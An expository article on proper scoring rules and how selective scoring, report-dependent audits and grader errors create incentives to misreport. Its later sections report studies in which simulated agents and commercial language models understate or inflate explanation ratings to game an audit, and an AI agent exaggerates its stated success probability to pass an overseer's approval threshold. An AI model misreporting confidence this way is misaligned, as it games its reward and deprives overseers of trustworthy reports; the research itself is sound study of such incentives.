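# Proper Scoring Rules When Only Some Forecasts Are Scored or the Grader Can Be Wrong

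## When does a scoring rule reward honest probabilities?

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to a probability forecast based on the outcome that followed. Meteorologists use scoring rules to check weather forecasts, economists to pay people for saying what they believe, forecasting websites to rank their users, and statisticians to fit models. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who wants the best average score can do no better than state the probability she believes. The theory is old and mostly settled for the case where every forecast eventually meets an outcome and somebody records that outcome correctly. In practice, one or the other condition often fails. Questions lapse without an answer, an employer checks only a sample of claims, a decision rules out the option whose result somebody had forecast, and graders make mistakes.

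Proper scoring rules solve a problem that arose in weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, complained that forecasters could do well by "hedging" or "playing the system", since predicting how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than predicting the weather. He wanted a way to check forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to say anything other than what they thought.

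### Reports, beliefs and expected scores

Take a question with a yes or no answer, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Write p for the forecaster's belief, the probability she holds, and r for her report, the probability she states. The two may differ. Write x for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule S assigns a number S(r, x) to each report and outcome, and by her own lights the forecaster expects a score of

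p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0).

If S is a reward, the rule is proper when, for every p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper when every other report has a lower expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that some authors treat scores as rewards and others as penalties to minimize. The two conventions differ only in sign.

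Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report maximizes the forecaster's expected score, but other reports may do equally well unless the rule is strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the example of the zero-one rule, which is proper but not strictly proper. It gives a score of 1 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7 expects a score of 0.7 whether she reports 0.7, 0.51 or 1. She therefore has no reason to prefer the honest report, and readers learn from her report only which outcome she thinks is more likely.

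All of this assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average score. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, notes that this means assuming she is risk neutral (indifferent between a gamble and receiving its average payoff for certain), which is often unrealistic for people.

### The Brier score

Brier's rule, in the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, charges the forecaster the squared difference between report and outcome, (r − x)². Lower is better. With belief p her expected loss is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + r², and adding and subtracting p² turns this into

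p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

The term p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and her report doesn't affect it. The other term, the penalty for misreporting, is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she loses 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it does not, which averages to 0.21 with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If she reports 0.9, she loses only 0.01 when the event happens but 0.81 when it does not, for an average of 0.25. If she reports 1, she loses 0 when the event happens and 1 when it does not, for an average of 0.30.

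A misreport raises the expected penalty by the square of its size, so small misreports add very little. Reporting 0.75 instead of 0.70 adds only 0.0025 on average, so even a weak outside interest will change the report. If this forecaster also receives a benefit equal to one tenth of whatever number she reports, her best report becomes 0.75. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a weather forecaster who advises a mayor on whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall, and who is related to the hall's owner.

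Brier's original formula added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores ran from 0 to 2 and were twice the modern ones. He illustrated it with ten real forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. Saying 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 0.2 every time 0.44. He thought a forecaster who tried to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones would soon learn that he was "fooling nobody but himself".

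### The logarithmic rule, and a rule that fails

The logarithmic rule pays the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened: ln r if the event occurs and ln(1 − r) if it does not. These numbers are negative, and zero is the best possible. Compared with honesty, a report of r costs her on average

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

a quantity that statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is positive unless r = p, so this rule is strictly proper too.

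The two rules treat overconfidence very differently. Under the Brier rule the worst possible loss is 1. Under the logarithmic rule a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus, a forecasting website whose scores all derive from the logarithmic rule, explains in its *Scores FAQ* that moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if she is wrong. The site limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice between proper rules also affects who wins a contest. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data.

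The rule most people would invent first is the linear rule, which pays r if the event occurs and 1 − r if it does not, where r is the reported probability. For someone who believes the probability is p, the expected payment is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r. This is a straight line in r, so reporting 1 maximizes it when p is above one half, and reporting 0 maximizes it when p is below one half. Metaculus uses the example of rolling a six with a fair die, where an honest report of 17% earns about 0.72 on average, 5% earns 0.80, and 0% would earn 0.83. The table shows how much someone who believes 0.7 gains by exaggerating.

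| Report | Expected Brier loss (lower is better) | Expected logarithmic loss (lower is better) | Expected linear payment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.70 |

### Which rules are proper

Leonard Savage characterised all proper rules in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery published a rigorous version in 2007. Any convex function G on the interval from 0 to 1 (a curve that never bends downwards), with slope G′, gives a proper rule with S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) and S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r). A forecaster with belief p who reports r expects G(r) + (p − r)G′(r), which is the height at p of the line that touches the curve at r. A convex curve never dips below its tangent lines, so the most she can expect is G(p), which she gets by reporting p. If the curve has no straight stretches, every other report does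 worse and the rule is strictly proper. Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex curve in this way, apart from some exceptions involving infinite scores. The Brier rule, taken as a reward, comes from G(p) = −p(1 − p), the logarithmic rule from p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), and the zero-one rule from the larger of p and 1 − p. The zero-one curve is two straight lines meeting at one half, so that rule is proper but not strictly proper.

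### What constants do

A proper score stays proper if you multiply it by a positive constant or add a constant to it. Multiplying scales the expected score by the same factor for every report, and adding shifts it by the same amount, so the best report doesn't change. A negative multiplier turns the reward into a penalty and reverses the ranking of reports. The added amount can depend on the outcome, as long as it doesn't depend on the report. For example, an employer who pays $10 minus $10 times the Brier loss, plus $5 whenever it rains, still gets honest forecasts of rain because the forecaster can't affect the weather.

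Designers use this freedom to make scores easier to read. Metaculus found that users disliked a score that was always negative, so its Baseline score stretches and shifts the logarithmic rule until a forecast of 50% scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely and says so gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, which averages to +28 at her 80% belief. If she says 90% instead, she gets +85 or −232, and the average falls to about +22.

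The multiplier, unlike the added amount, must be the same for both outcomes. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. This divisor depends on the outcome, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that the resulting score is generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier score the gain from exploiting this shrinks toward zero as the number of independent forecasts grows.

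Adding a constant to the score is harmless because the forecaster receives it whatever she reports. If her report affects whether she is scored, it also affects whether she receives the constant.

### Prices and confidence as reports

Prediction markets also elicit probabilities. In what *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) calls a "winner-take-all" contract, a buyer pays some price and receives one dollar if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. At a price of 62 cents, a trader who puts the probability at 0.7 expects to make 8 cents by buying, and one who puts it at 0.5 expects to make 12 cents by selling. Traders buy below their own probability and sell above it, and the price settles where the two sides balance. People read a price of 62 cents as a 62% chance, but this is an approximation. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, which models how such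 prices form, found them "useful (albeit sometimes biased)" as estimates of traders' average belief. The gap between price and average belief depends on how traders' beliefs vary and how much they dislike risk.

The Brier score can be built from contracts that pay 1 if the event happens. Suppose a forecaster is offered a tiny contract at every price between 0 and 1, and we buy her all those priced below her report r. She makes r − r²/2 if the event happens and loses r²/2 if it does not. These payoffs are half the Brier reward, up to an added constant for each outcome. She wants every contract priced below her belief and none priced above it, so she does best by reporting her belief.

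A developer can ask a language model, a program trained to produce text, for a probability in much the same way. The prompt requests an answer and a number r between 0 and 1 for how likely the answer is to be correct. A grader then marks the answer right or wrong, and the developer trains the model on a reward of 1 − (r − x)², where x is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In theory, this works whether or not the model has beliefs. Suppose the grader marks 70% of answers correct within a group that the model cannot tell apart. Then a stated confidence of 0.7 earns an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.75 for a confidence of 0.9 and 0.70 for a confidence of 1. Experiments are needed to find out what training does in practice.

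### The four assumptions

Each of these arguments relies on the same sum, p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² or its equivalent for another rule, and the sum is correct only under four assumptions.

One assumption is that every forecast gets a score. Consider a question about whether a government has a secret weapons programme. A leak would settle it as yes, but if there is no programme the question might never be settled. The weights on the two terms of the expected score are then no longer p and 1 − p, because a "yes" is more likely to be scored than a "no". An auditor who checks only the confident claims breaks the same assumption, because whether a forecast is scored then depends on the reported probability.

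The sum also treats p as fixed while the forecaster chooses r, so her report must not affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it. A published forecast that a bank will fail may help cause the failure. A forecast that a treatment will not work may persuade the doctor to withhold it, and then nobody observes whether it would have worked.

A forecaster's score must not depend on when the answer arrives. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, a question that can resolve early only as a yes. If the site averaged a forecaster's score only over the days until the question resolved, she could gain by stating nearly 100% at the start and lowering the number later. To prevent this, Metaculus gives a score of zero for each day between an early answer and the planned closing date.

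Finally, the recorded outcome has to be correct. A forecaster who is certain a claim is true, but knows that the grader wrongly rejects one in ten true claims, gets her best expected score by reporting 0.9.

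## What if some outcomes are more likely to be scored than others?

Take again the question of whether a government has a secret weapons programme, which will probably lapse if there is no programme. Write a for the chance that the forecaster gets a score if the event is real, and b for the chance that she gets one if it is not. Assume that an unscored forecast pays nothing and that her report has no influence on a or b. Her expected reward is then

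p · a · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · b · S(r, 0).

The two weights, pa and (1 − p)b, no longer add up to 1. Dividing both by their sum turns them back into probabilities, and because the sum does not contain r, this leaves the best report where it was. What remains is the ordinary expected score of somebody who believes the event has probability

q = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

A proper rule gives that person the highest expected score for reporting q, so q is also a best report for our forecaster, and the only one if the rule is strictly proper. The value q is also the probability of the event given that she gets a score.

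Suppose p = 0.2, a = 1 and b = 0.25. Out of 100 such questions, 20 turn out yes and all of them are scored. The other 80 turn out no and 20 of them are scored. Half the scored questions are therefore yeses, so her best report is 0.5. With a reward of 1 − (r − x)², she averages 0.264 per question over all 100 if she honestly reports 0.2, and 0.300 if she reports 0.5.

In terms of odds, the formula is q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × a/b, so only the ratio of a to b matters. If every question has a one in ten chance of being scored whatever the answer, the honest report is still best.

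| Belief p | Best report if a/b = 2 | Best report if a/b = 4 | Best report if a/b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

She uses her own estimates of a and b in this calculation, so two forecasters who agree about the weapons programme may still report different numbers if they disagree about how often such questions lapse.

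### The forecaster's dilemma

Newspapers and courts tend to examine forecasts after something terrible has happened and ignore them otherwise, which makes a large and b close to zero. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gave this problem its name. One of its examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter after prosecutors accused them of failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

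The general theorem comes from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. If the score from any proper rule is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, the forecaster does best by multiplying her probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose she gives 70% to a dry day, 25% to moderate rain and 5% to a flood, and her forecast is ten times as likely to be scored after a flood as after either of the other outcomes. Her best report for a flood is about 34%. With only two outcomes, the theorem reduces to the formula for q. *Properization*, by Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), adds that the weighted rule is improper unless the weight is the same for every outcome.

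Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 observations, each the sum of a random signal and random noise with twice the signal's variance. A perfect forecaster knew the signal and used it correctly. An "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution and gave the same forecast every time. An "extremist" knew the signal but always added 2.5 to it, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the observations. The table compares their scores on all the observations and on the largest 5%, and lower scores are better.

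| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, largest 5% | Logarithmic loss, all cases | Logarithmic loss, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme cases that make the news. This reversal occurs only when there is a good deal of noise. When the signal accounted for nearly all the variation, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases.

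Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in real data when they compared four statistical models that forecast US economic growth and inflation between 1985 and 2011. For growth one quarter ahead, a model whose coefficients and volatility could drift over time beat a simpler one with fixed coefficients over all quarters, with a logarithmic loss of 0.83 against 1.04. On the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth, the simpler model had the lower loss, 1.63 against 2.02. It generally gave wider ranges, which probably helped it when only unusual quarters counted. For inflation, scoring only the high quarters made all four models look implausibly better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting the current quarter.

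A similar dispute is under way about AI weather models, which learn from past weather data instead of simulating physics. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three of them with a physics-based model from the European weather centre, using record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the records that actually occurred, while the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models forecast extremes too rarely. The physics-based model forecast them more often, and most of the points it lost were for false alarms, which aren't counted if days without a record are left out.

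### Which selections do no harm

An evaluator can leave out most forecasts without creating this problem. If the evaluator scores only forecasts for coastal towns, or only those for the hurricane season, the forecaster knows when she makes a forecast whether it will be scored. Whether the storm arrives doesn't change that, so a equals b and the best report is p. Tossing a coin to decide which forecasts to score is also harmless, because the toss doesn't depend on the outcome either.

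The forecaster has to know the facts that the evaluator selects on. Suppose the evaluator scores only days on which a morning satellite picture showed a storm forming, and the forecaster has not seen the picture. She puts the chance of a storm at 0.1, and she knows that such a picture precedes 90% of storms and 10% of calm days. Then a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and her best report is 0.5, because the picture is evidence about the outcome even though the evaluator never looked at the outcome itself.

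Grouping cases by outcome can make a good forecast look biased even when the evaluator keeps every case. Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, asks what a perfect forecaster should have predicted, on average, for grocery items that sold 1,234 times in a day. The answer depends on how well all the other items sell. For unusually high sales, it is normally lower than the 1,234 most people give, because such days are partly luck. Items that sold nothing are the clearest case. A forecast of average sales is always above zero, so every one of those items looks overestimated, however good the forecast.

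Tichy's condition is that evaluators should group cases by forecast and compare each group's average outcome with the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 days and 80% on another 100, and it rains on 20 of the first set and 80 of the second. If we group by outcome, her average forecast was 68% on the wet days and 32% on the dry ones, which makes her forecasts look too cautious. But when we group by forecast, it rained on exactly the share of days she stated for each group.

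This works as a check on all of a forecaster's existing forecasts. If the evaluator then scores only some of the groups, the forecaster can change her number to get into a better group, and her report then affects her chance of being scored.

### Scores for extremes that stay proper

A flood agency has good reason to care more about forecasts of heavy rain than of drizzle. It can give questions about heavy rain more weight if it sets the weights beforehand and scores those questions whatever the outcome.

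A forecast of tomorrow's rainfall implies a probability for "more than 10 millimetres", another for "more than 50 millimetres", and so on for every threshold. The continuous ranked probability score is the sum of the Brier scores at all these thresholds. Gneiting and Ranjan's weighted version lets the agency count some thresholds more than others, or only those above 50 millimetres. Each Brier score is proper and the weights don't depend on the outcome, so the total is proper too. Dry days are still scored, so someone who predicts a flood every day is penalised on each of them. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the perfect forecaster scored 0.018 on a version of this rule that counted only the top 5% of the range, and the extremist scored 0.575 (lower is better).

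The logarithmic rule has two similar adaptations. The conditional likelihood score counts only outcomes in the region of interest, but it first divides the forecaster's probabilities by the total she gave to that region. Exaggerating the chance of a flood gains her nothing because the exaggeration cancels. But a forecaster who expects floods every week also gets the same score as one who expects them every century, as long as they agree on how bad floods are when they come. The censored likelihood score fixes this by adding a logarithmic score for whether the outcome falls in the region. Holzmann and Klar proved in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) that, under a combination of this kind, forecasters get their best expected score only by being honest about everything inside the region, including its total probability.

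These weighted scoring rules remove the reward for exaggeration, but Lerch and colleagues found that they did not consistently pick the better of two forecasts more often than ordinary scores did. When the threshold is so high that no observation exceeds it, the weighted score favours whichever forecast gave less probability to values above it. Biegert and colleagues found that a weighted squared error can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which may encourage cautious forecasts. Lerch and colleagues conclude that arguably the only remedy is to evaluate all the available cases.

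### Called-off bets and annulled questions

Sometimes people exclude outcomes on purpose. In horse racing, bookmakers commonly return the stake if the horse doesn't run. Suppose a contract costs q, pays 1 if the horse runs and wins, pays nothing if it runs and loses, and refunds q if it doesn't run. The buyer's expected profit is r(p − q), where r is the probability that the horse runs and p is the probability that it wins if it runs, so the fair price is p.

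The formula from the start of the section gives the same answer. If the horse has an 80% chance of running and a 25% chance of winning if it does, its overall chance of winning is 0.2. Every win is scored, so a = 1. The horse fails to win with probability 0.8 and runs and loses with probability 0.6, so b = 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25.

A forecaster who reports 0.25 is honestly answering a different question, which can mislead readers. Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a peace treaty this year and lapses if the talks collapse. A forecaster believes the talks have a 50% chance of surviving and that a treaty is 70% likely if they do. She should report 70%. An aid agency deciding whether to prepare for peace needs the overall chance of a treaty, which is 35%, and it can't calculate that from her report alone.

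Metaculus uses called-off questions in its conditional pairs. One question in a pair might ask whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and the other whether it will rain tomorrow if it doesn't rain today. Once today's weather is known, the site annuls the question whose condition failed and scores only the other one. If a forecaster gives 60% to the first and 20% to the second, and the chance of rain today is 30%, her forecasts imply a 32% chance of rain tomorrow.

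Other questions go unscored because something went wrong, and since April 2023 Metaculus has had two labels for them. A question resolves as Ambiguous when nobody can tell what happened, for instance because reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. The site annuls a question when the facts are clear but the question didn't anticipate them, or when one of its assumptions failed. The competition rules of Metaculus (2025) leave the final decision to the site's sole discretion.

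Unscored questions distort forecasts when one outcome is more likely to go unscored than the other. If a storm cancels a football match, the lapsed question does no harm, provided that storms don't favour either team. But suppose the question is whether a country's unemployment rate will pass 10%, and the government is known to withhold half of the figures above 10%. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 50% should report one third to get the best expected score. The same bias can enter a test set built only from questions that resolved.

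Metaculus warns about questions that have no clear way to resolve as No and so can realistically end only as Yes or Annulled. It considers them biased and says they create bad incentives unless the site annuls them. In the formula, b is zero for these questions, so the best report is 100%. Annulling the question whatever happens sets a to zero too, which removes the incentive to exaggerate but also any reward for forecasting well.

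The person who decides whether to void a question may also have bet on it. *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, an essay by dreev, a user of the prediction market site Manifold, gives a hypothetical example. Resolving a market as "N/A" cancels all trades and returns the money. Someone opens a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on yes. When no aliens come, they start an argument about what "aliens" meant and then suggest that the fairest thing is to refund everyone. Dreev's rule of thumb is that voiding may be fair if the ambiguity was no more likely to arise under one answer than another.

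One comment on the essay describes a Manifold market on the 2024 US presidential election that had no entry for Kamala Harris when she replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, and nobody could add one. The moderators decided to void the market only if she won. A trader who gave Donald Trump 50% and Harris 49% should then have paid up to 98 cents for a contract paying a dollar if Trump won. People also discussed the alternative of voiding the market whoever won.

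### Undoing the weights

If the scorer knows a and b, and neither is zero, it can fix this by dividing each score by the chance of recording it, giving S(r, 1)/a for a yes and S(r, 0)/b for a no. In the expected reward, a and b cancel, leaving the ordinary expected score. In the example with p = 0.2, only one no in four is scored, so each of those scores is multiplied by four. The honest report now averages 0.84, and a report of 0.5 averages 0.75.

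The repair depends on accurate estimates. If the scorer thinks b is 0.25 when it is really 0.20, the best report for this forecaster is 0.24. The repair also makes scores more erratic. If only one no in a hundred is scored, that no has to count a hundred times, so a few lucky or unlucky questions can decide who looks skilled.

Brehmer and Gneiting describe another fix, which keeps scores at their usual size. For each belief, the scorer works out which report would have the best expected score under the flawed rule, then scores the forecaster as if she had made that report. In the example, she reports 0.2 and the scorer treats it as 0.5. She can't gain by exaggerating, because the scorer already makes the best adjustment for the belief she reports. The conditional likelihood score for extremes arises in the same way.

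None of this works if b is zero and only scored questions earn a reward. Suppose nobody can ever establish that the weapons programme does not exist. By the formula, the best report is then 1 whether the forecaster thinks the programme 1% or 99% likely. Dividing the scores for "no" by b can't fix this, because b is zero and there are no such scores. No other rule helps either. Whatever reward V(r) the designer gives for a report r when the programme comes to light, the forecaster expects p · a · V(r), and the same report maximizes this for every p above zero. The proper rules for extremes also fail, because using them requires knowing that the ordinary outcome occurred.

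The designer can do better by asking whether convincing evidence of the programme will have appeared by a certain date, rather than whether the programme exists. Everyone then gets a score, even if no evidence appears, and the honest answer is pa. But a forecaster who thinks the programme is 80% likely to exist, with a one in four chance of exposure if it does, gives the same answer as one who thinks it is 20% likely to exist and certain to be exposed if it does. Both expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring scheme can tell them apart. The reader can recover p only by knowing a.

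Medical statisticians face a version of this problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) treats "still alive at the end of the study" as a separate outcome and scores it. A rule can then be strictly proper for forecasts of survival up to that date, but it gives forecasters no incentive to report honestly when they expect the survivors to die.

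## What if the report decides whether it gets checked?

In the weapons example, the forecaster could not influence her chance of getting a score. But auditors often choose what to check by looking at what people claim. A tax office looks harder at large deductions, and a manager may check only the claims that an employee is most sure about. Write c(r) for the audit probability, the chance that somebody checks and scores a report of r, and suppose that an unchecked report pays nothing. The forecaster's expected payment is then

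c(r) × [p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)].

The part in brackets is the ordinary expected score, which is highest at r = p under a proper rule, but the product may be highest somewhere else. If she moves her report slightly away from p, the part in brackets hardly changes because it is at its peak there, but c(r) may change a good deal. She therefore gains by moving towards reports that attract more checks if she expects a positive score from a check, and away from them if she expects a negative one.

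### One audit rule, two opposite lies

Suppose an employer checks every report above 0.8 and one in ten of the others. It pays −(r − x)² for a checked report r with outcome x and nothing for an unchecked one, so a check can only cost the forecaster money. If she believes 0.9 and reports it, she expects −0.09. If she reports 0.8, she expects −0.10 when checked, but the employer checks only one such report in ten, so she expects −0.01 overall. Reporting 0.8 is better for her than reporting honestly whenever her belief is between 0.8 and about 0.996.

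Now suppose the employer adds 1 to the payment, making it 1 − (r − x)². A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it earns 0.79 on average when the employer checks her. The employer checks that report only one time in ten, so she expects 0.079. If she reports just above 0.8, the employer always checks and she expects about 0.78. Everyone with a belief of 0.8 or less does better by reporting just above 0.8. Even someone who is certain that the event won't happen expects about 0.36 from this lie, and only 0.10 from an honest report of 0.

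The first payment makes confident people understate their confidence, and the second makes doubtful people overstate theirs. The two payments differ only by a constant of 1, which did not distort reports when every forecast was scored. Here the forecaster receives the constant only if the employer checks her, so it rewards her for attracting a check. If the employer paid the extra 1 to everybody, checked or not, people would go back to understating.

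No single constant in between gives a check an expected score of zero for every belief. A constant of 0.09 does so for forecasters who believe 0.9 or 0.1, but one who believes 0.7 would need 0.21. Every strictly proper rule has this problem, because an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex curve G(p) with no straight stretches, and such a curve can cross zero at most twice. If the audit probability rises steadily with the report, a single constant therefore removes the incentive to lie for at most two beliefs.

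### Paying for unchecked reports

An employer could also pay for unchecked reports. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a home exam in which students state their own scores, between 0 and 1, and the teacher re-examines some of them. The obvious scheme gives unchecked students the grade they claimed and applies a proper scoring rule to the rest. Under this scheme, honesty is every student's best choice only if the teacher re-examines everybody. A student who knows nothing and claims 0.01 gains 0.01 if the teacher doesn't check and loses 0.0001 if the teacher does. To deter her, the teacher must check with a probability of at least 99%, and smaller lies require an even higher probability.

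Honest reporting is possible if the teacher sets the rewards for checked and unchecked students together. In Meir and colleagues' simplest scheme, the teacher checks a claim of r with probability r. An unchecked student gets r + 1/4, and a checked student gets 2s − 3/4, where s is the score in the second exam. A student whose true average is t expects 1/4 + 2rt − r², which is highest at r = t.

The same scheme works for a probability forecast if we replace s with the outcome. A forecaster who believes 0.7 expects 0.74 from an honest report and 0.70 from a report of 0.9, even though the report determines how likely a check is. But the employer has to check 70% of such reports, and a checked forecaster can lose 0.75. It is simpler to check at random, regardless of the report, or to reweight scores by the audit probability.

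### Explanations from language models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, found both lies when language models made several reports at once. The models answered a question and then rated, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input had influenced the answer. To check a rating, the researchers replaced that part of the input three times and scored the rating by its squared distance from the fraction of replacements that changed the answer.

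Three tests give a noisy estimate, so even a perfect rating loses points. If a part of the input changes the answer half the time, an honest rating of 0.5 still loses about 0.08 on average. When checks go mostly to the parts that a model rates as important, the model can avoid this loss by rating parts as unimportant. Zhang and colleagues computed the best reports for a simulated agent that cared only about its score, and it wrongly rated 36.9% of the parts zero. When they added a bonus for each rated part that got checked, the agent exaggerated instead, giving ratings of around 0.39 to parts that had no influence. Checking such a part changes the score by the bonus minus the square of the rating, so any rating below the square root of the bonus raises the score.

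The evidence on real models is weaker. Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models a menu of possible reports. When the menu listed each report's expected payment, the models nearly always chose to hide influences if checks depended on the ratings, and to be honest if they did not. This mostly tests whether a model can pick the largest number from a list. When given only a description of the audit rule, the models adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they moved in the predicted direction, but Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the models reached the best strategy.

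### Choosing which questions to answer

A forecaster who can skip questions controls her audit probability, since it is zero for any question she leaves blank. If the website adds up −(r − x)² over the questions she answers, she can get the best possible total, zero, by answering nothing. If it adds up 1 − (r − x)², each honest answer adds at least 0.75 on average, even if she knows nothing and says 50%. She should then answer every question, and she may do better to spend a second on each of a thousand questions than an hour on one.

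A 2021 dispute over the points that Metaculus then awarded was about this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considered using Metaculus forecasts in his weekly coronavirus roundup but disliked the scoring. He and Ross Rheingans-Yoo agreed that the rule was proper but objected that it gave poor incentives about whether to forecast and how hard to work. On many questions, a user gained points even if she was as wrong as possible. On PredictIt, a prediction market where people traded for money, somebody who made a thousand random bets would have lost a lot of money.

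Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the site becomes more useful when people make more predictions, so a small reward for taking part was sensible. Accurate users still earned far more points. He also pointed out that the best way to collect points without thinking was to copy the existing crowd forecast, which leaves that forecast unchanged. But copying makes a crowd look more certain than it is, because a thousand people may seem to agree when most of them only copied the forecast.

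A website that ranks people by their average score gives them the opposite incentive, to avoid hard questions. An honest forecaster with belief p expects a Brier loss of p(1 − p). If her average so far is 0.16, any question she puts between 20% and 80% has a higher expected loss than that, so answering it raises her expected average. The forecaster Nuño Sempere and a co-author described this problem in a forum post, but their rule of thumb gives too narrow a range. Under their rule, a forecaster with an average of 0.16 would skip only questions between 40% and 60%, yet a question at 30% has an expected loss of 0.21.

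One remedy is to score people relative to the crowd. If the crowd's forecast is m and the forecaster believes p, she expects to beat the crowd by (p − m)². Copying the crowd then earns nothing, the same as skipping the question. A developer of the software behind Good Judgment Open, another forecasting website, replied to the post that this encourages people to answer where they can improve the crowd's forecast, "which is exactly what we want".

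Sempere's counterexample was a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. A forecaster who is sure it won't fail beats a crowd forecast of 3% by only 0.0009. Good forecasters usually gain much more per question, so answering this one lowers their average, even though the difference between 0% and 3% matters a lot to people living downstream. Sempere had tried multiplying the scores on important questions to make small corrections worthwhile. Other options are to require an answer to every question or to treat a blank as the crowd's forecast. The developer thought such problems were minor compared with getting people to forecast at all.

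Metaculus replaced its old points with two scores in November 2023. The Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, still adds up over questions. Metaculus presents this as a feature, because users who share accurate predictions on more questions get higher totals. An honest forecaster never expects to lose Baseline points by answering, so copying the crowd on every question is still a way to raise one's total. The Peer score compares a forecaster with the other people who answered the same question, which adjusts for the question's difficulty and removes most of the gain from copying. Each score has its own leaderboard, so people who research a few questions deeply no longer have to compete with people who answer hundreds.

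### When confidence earns something besides a score

An incentive to misreport can arise even if every report gets a score. When only first place wins a prize, forecasters try to maximise their chance of finishing first rather than their average score. Sempere's example is a contest that asked about Joe Biden's margin in Georgia. A close race was most likely, but many people had already predicted one, so an extreme forecast gave a better chance of winning the prize. Organisers can reduce the problem by awarding the prize through a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets.

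Confidence can also earn permission to act. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study an AI agent that proposes an action and reports the probability that it will succeed. An overseer approves the action if the report reaches a threshold. The agent's reward is the negative of its Brier loss plus a bonus B if it gets approval. An agent with belief p below the threshold can either be honest and lose the bonus, or report exactly the threshold and pay an extra (threshold − p)² in Brier loss. It therefore exaggerates whenever

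B > (threshold − p)².

If the threshold is 0.8, an agent who believes 0.7 will report 0.8 for any bonus above 0.01. With a bonus of 0.04, every agent whose belief is between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8. If approval instead becomes gradually more likely as the report rises, the agent exaggerates by roughly half of B times the rate at which approval rises. The same effect moved the earlier forecaster, who received a tenth of whatever she reported, from 0.70 to 0.75.

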